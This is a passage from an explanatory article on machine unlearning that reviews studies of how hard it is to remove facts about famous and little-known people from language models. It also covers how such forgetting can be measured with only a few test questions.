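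Many of the facts in both studies aren't about people. UNLamb's examples include the atomic number of hassium and the discoverer of a pulsar. To forget the capital of France, a model has to lose only one link between two names, but to forget King it has to lose hundreds of facts while keeping what it knows about Stanley Kubrick. The results on frequency may apply to each of those facts separately, but they don't show how hard it is to remove all of them together.

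Other properties of a fact can predict how hard it is to remove. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) examines circuits, the connected parts of a model that work together to produce an answer. The model relied more on connections in early layers for facts that were easy to unlearn, and more on later layers for difficult ones. When the researchers used this difference to choose forget sets in advance, unlearning was 14.1 points less effective on the hard sets, averaged over five methods, and 3.3 points more effective on the easy ones. A measure like this could be useful for celebrities because it doesn't require access to the pretraining text.

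### What this means for a little-known person

*What Should LLMs Forget* cites figures showing that private individuals make 84% of the requests Google receives to remove pages from search results. Facts about these people would probably be easier to remove from a language model than facts about celebrities, if the model learned them at all, because they appear in fewer documents.

The way those documents are organized might also help. Wu and colleagues compared removing about 100 facts scattered across many invented people with removing every fact about 12 of them. The model had learned each person's facts together, in passages about that person. Removing whole people was more selective in all 18 comparisons. Those 12 people resemble someone who appears only on one web page about themselves, but not someone who appears as a witness in reports of another person's trial, because those reports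 also contain facts the model should keep.

However, one study of real people found that the less famous were not clearly easier to forget. In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) describe a person without naming them, for example as the founder of the space company Blue Origin, and ask which of four other facts concerns the same person. They used NPO to make Qwen3-8B forget famous and little-known people in three fields. They also checked whether the forgotten name appeared in the reasoning the model writes before its answer.

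| Field | Famous: correct answers | Famous: name in reasoning | Little-known: correct answers | Little-known: name in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 64.9% | 92.2% | 90.0% | 0% |
| Tennis | 79.0% | 74.0% | 60.0% | 0% |
| Acting | 36.6% | 76.7% | 62.5% | 0% |

The model never produced the names of little-known people, but it still matched their facts far more often than the 25% expected from guessing. Maharjan and Liu suggest that it links the facts directly, not through the name. If so, a filter that searches the output for a private person's name would miss the leak. But the evidence is weak, because the scores of 90%, 60% and 62.5% could come from as few as ten, five and eight questions, and the little-known people in this dataset have only about eight to eleven questions each on average.

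A shortage of questions is likely to affect any test on little-known people. *What Should LLMs Forget* measured how many basic facts, such as occupation and birthplace, 15 models knew about 100 well-known and 100 lesser-known people. To separate knowledge from guesses based on how a name sounds, the study compares the real name $h$ with scrambled versions $\tilde{h}$, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe". With the setting used in the study, the score for a possible answer $v$ simplifies to

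$$s(h,v) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{h}}\big[\text{NLL}(\tilde{h},v)\big] - \text{NLL}(h,v)$$

where NLL is the model's loss on a sentence stating the fact. The score is high if the real name makes the answer much more probable than the scrambled names do. A fact counted as known if a correct answer beat all the wrong ones in every wording. By this strict standard, Llama 3.1 8B knew 38.8% of the facts about well-known people and 22.4% of those about lesser-known people. Mistral Small, with 24 billion weights, knew none of the tested facts about 46 of the 100 lesser-known people, compared with 13 of the well-known ones.

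Even the lesser-known people had entries in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database, so a model would probably know less about a typical private individual. With few known facts, passing a test means little. Suppose a model fails $n$ independent questions about someone after unlearning. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true share of such questions that it could still answer may be as high as

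$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This is about 4% for 66 questions, the average per person in RWKU, and 45% for five questions. Asking about the same five facts in more ways would help to check those facts, but would not reveal others.

The person could supply a longer list of facts, but the model may never have learned some of them. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, training against unknown facts did extra damage to other knowledge, so it would be better to check first which facts the model knows. If it knows none, there may be nothing to unlearn.
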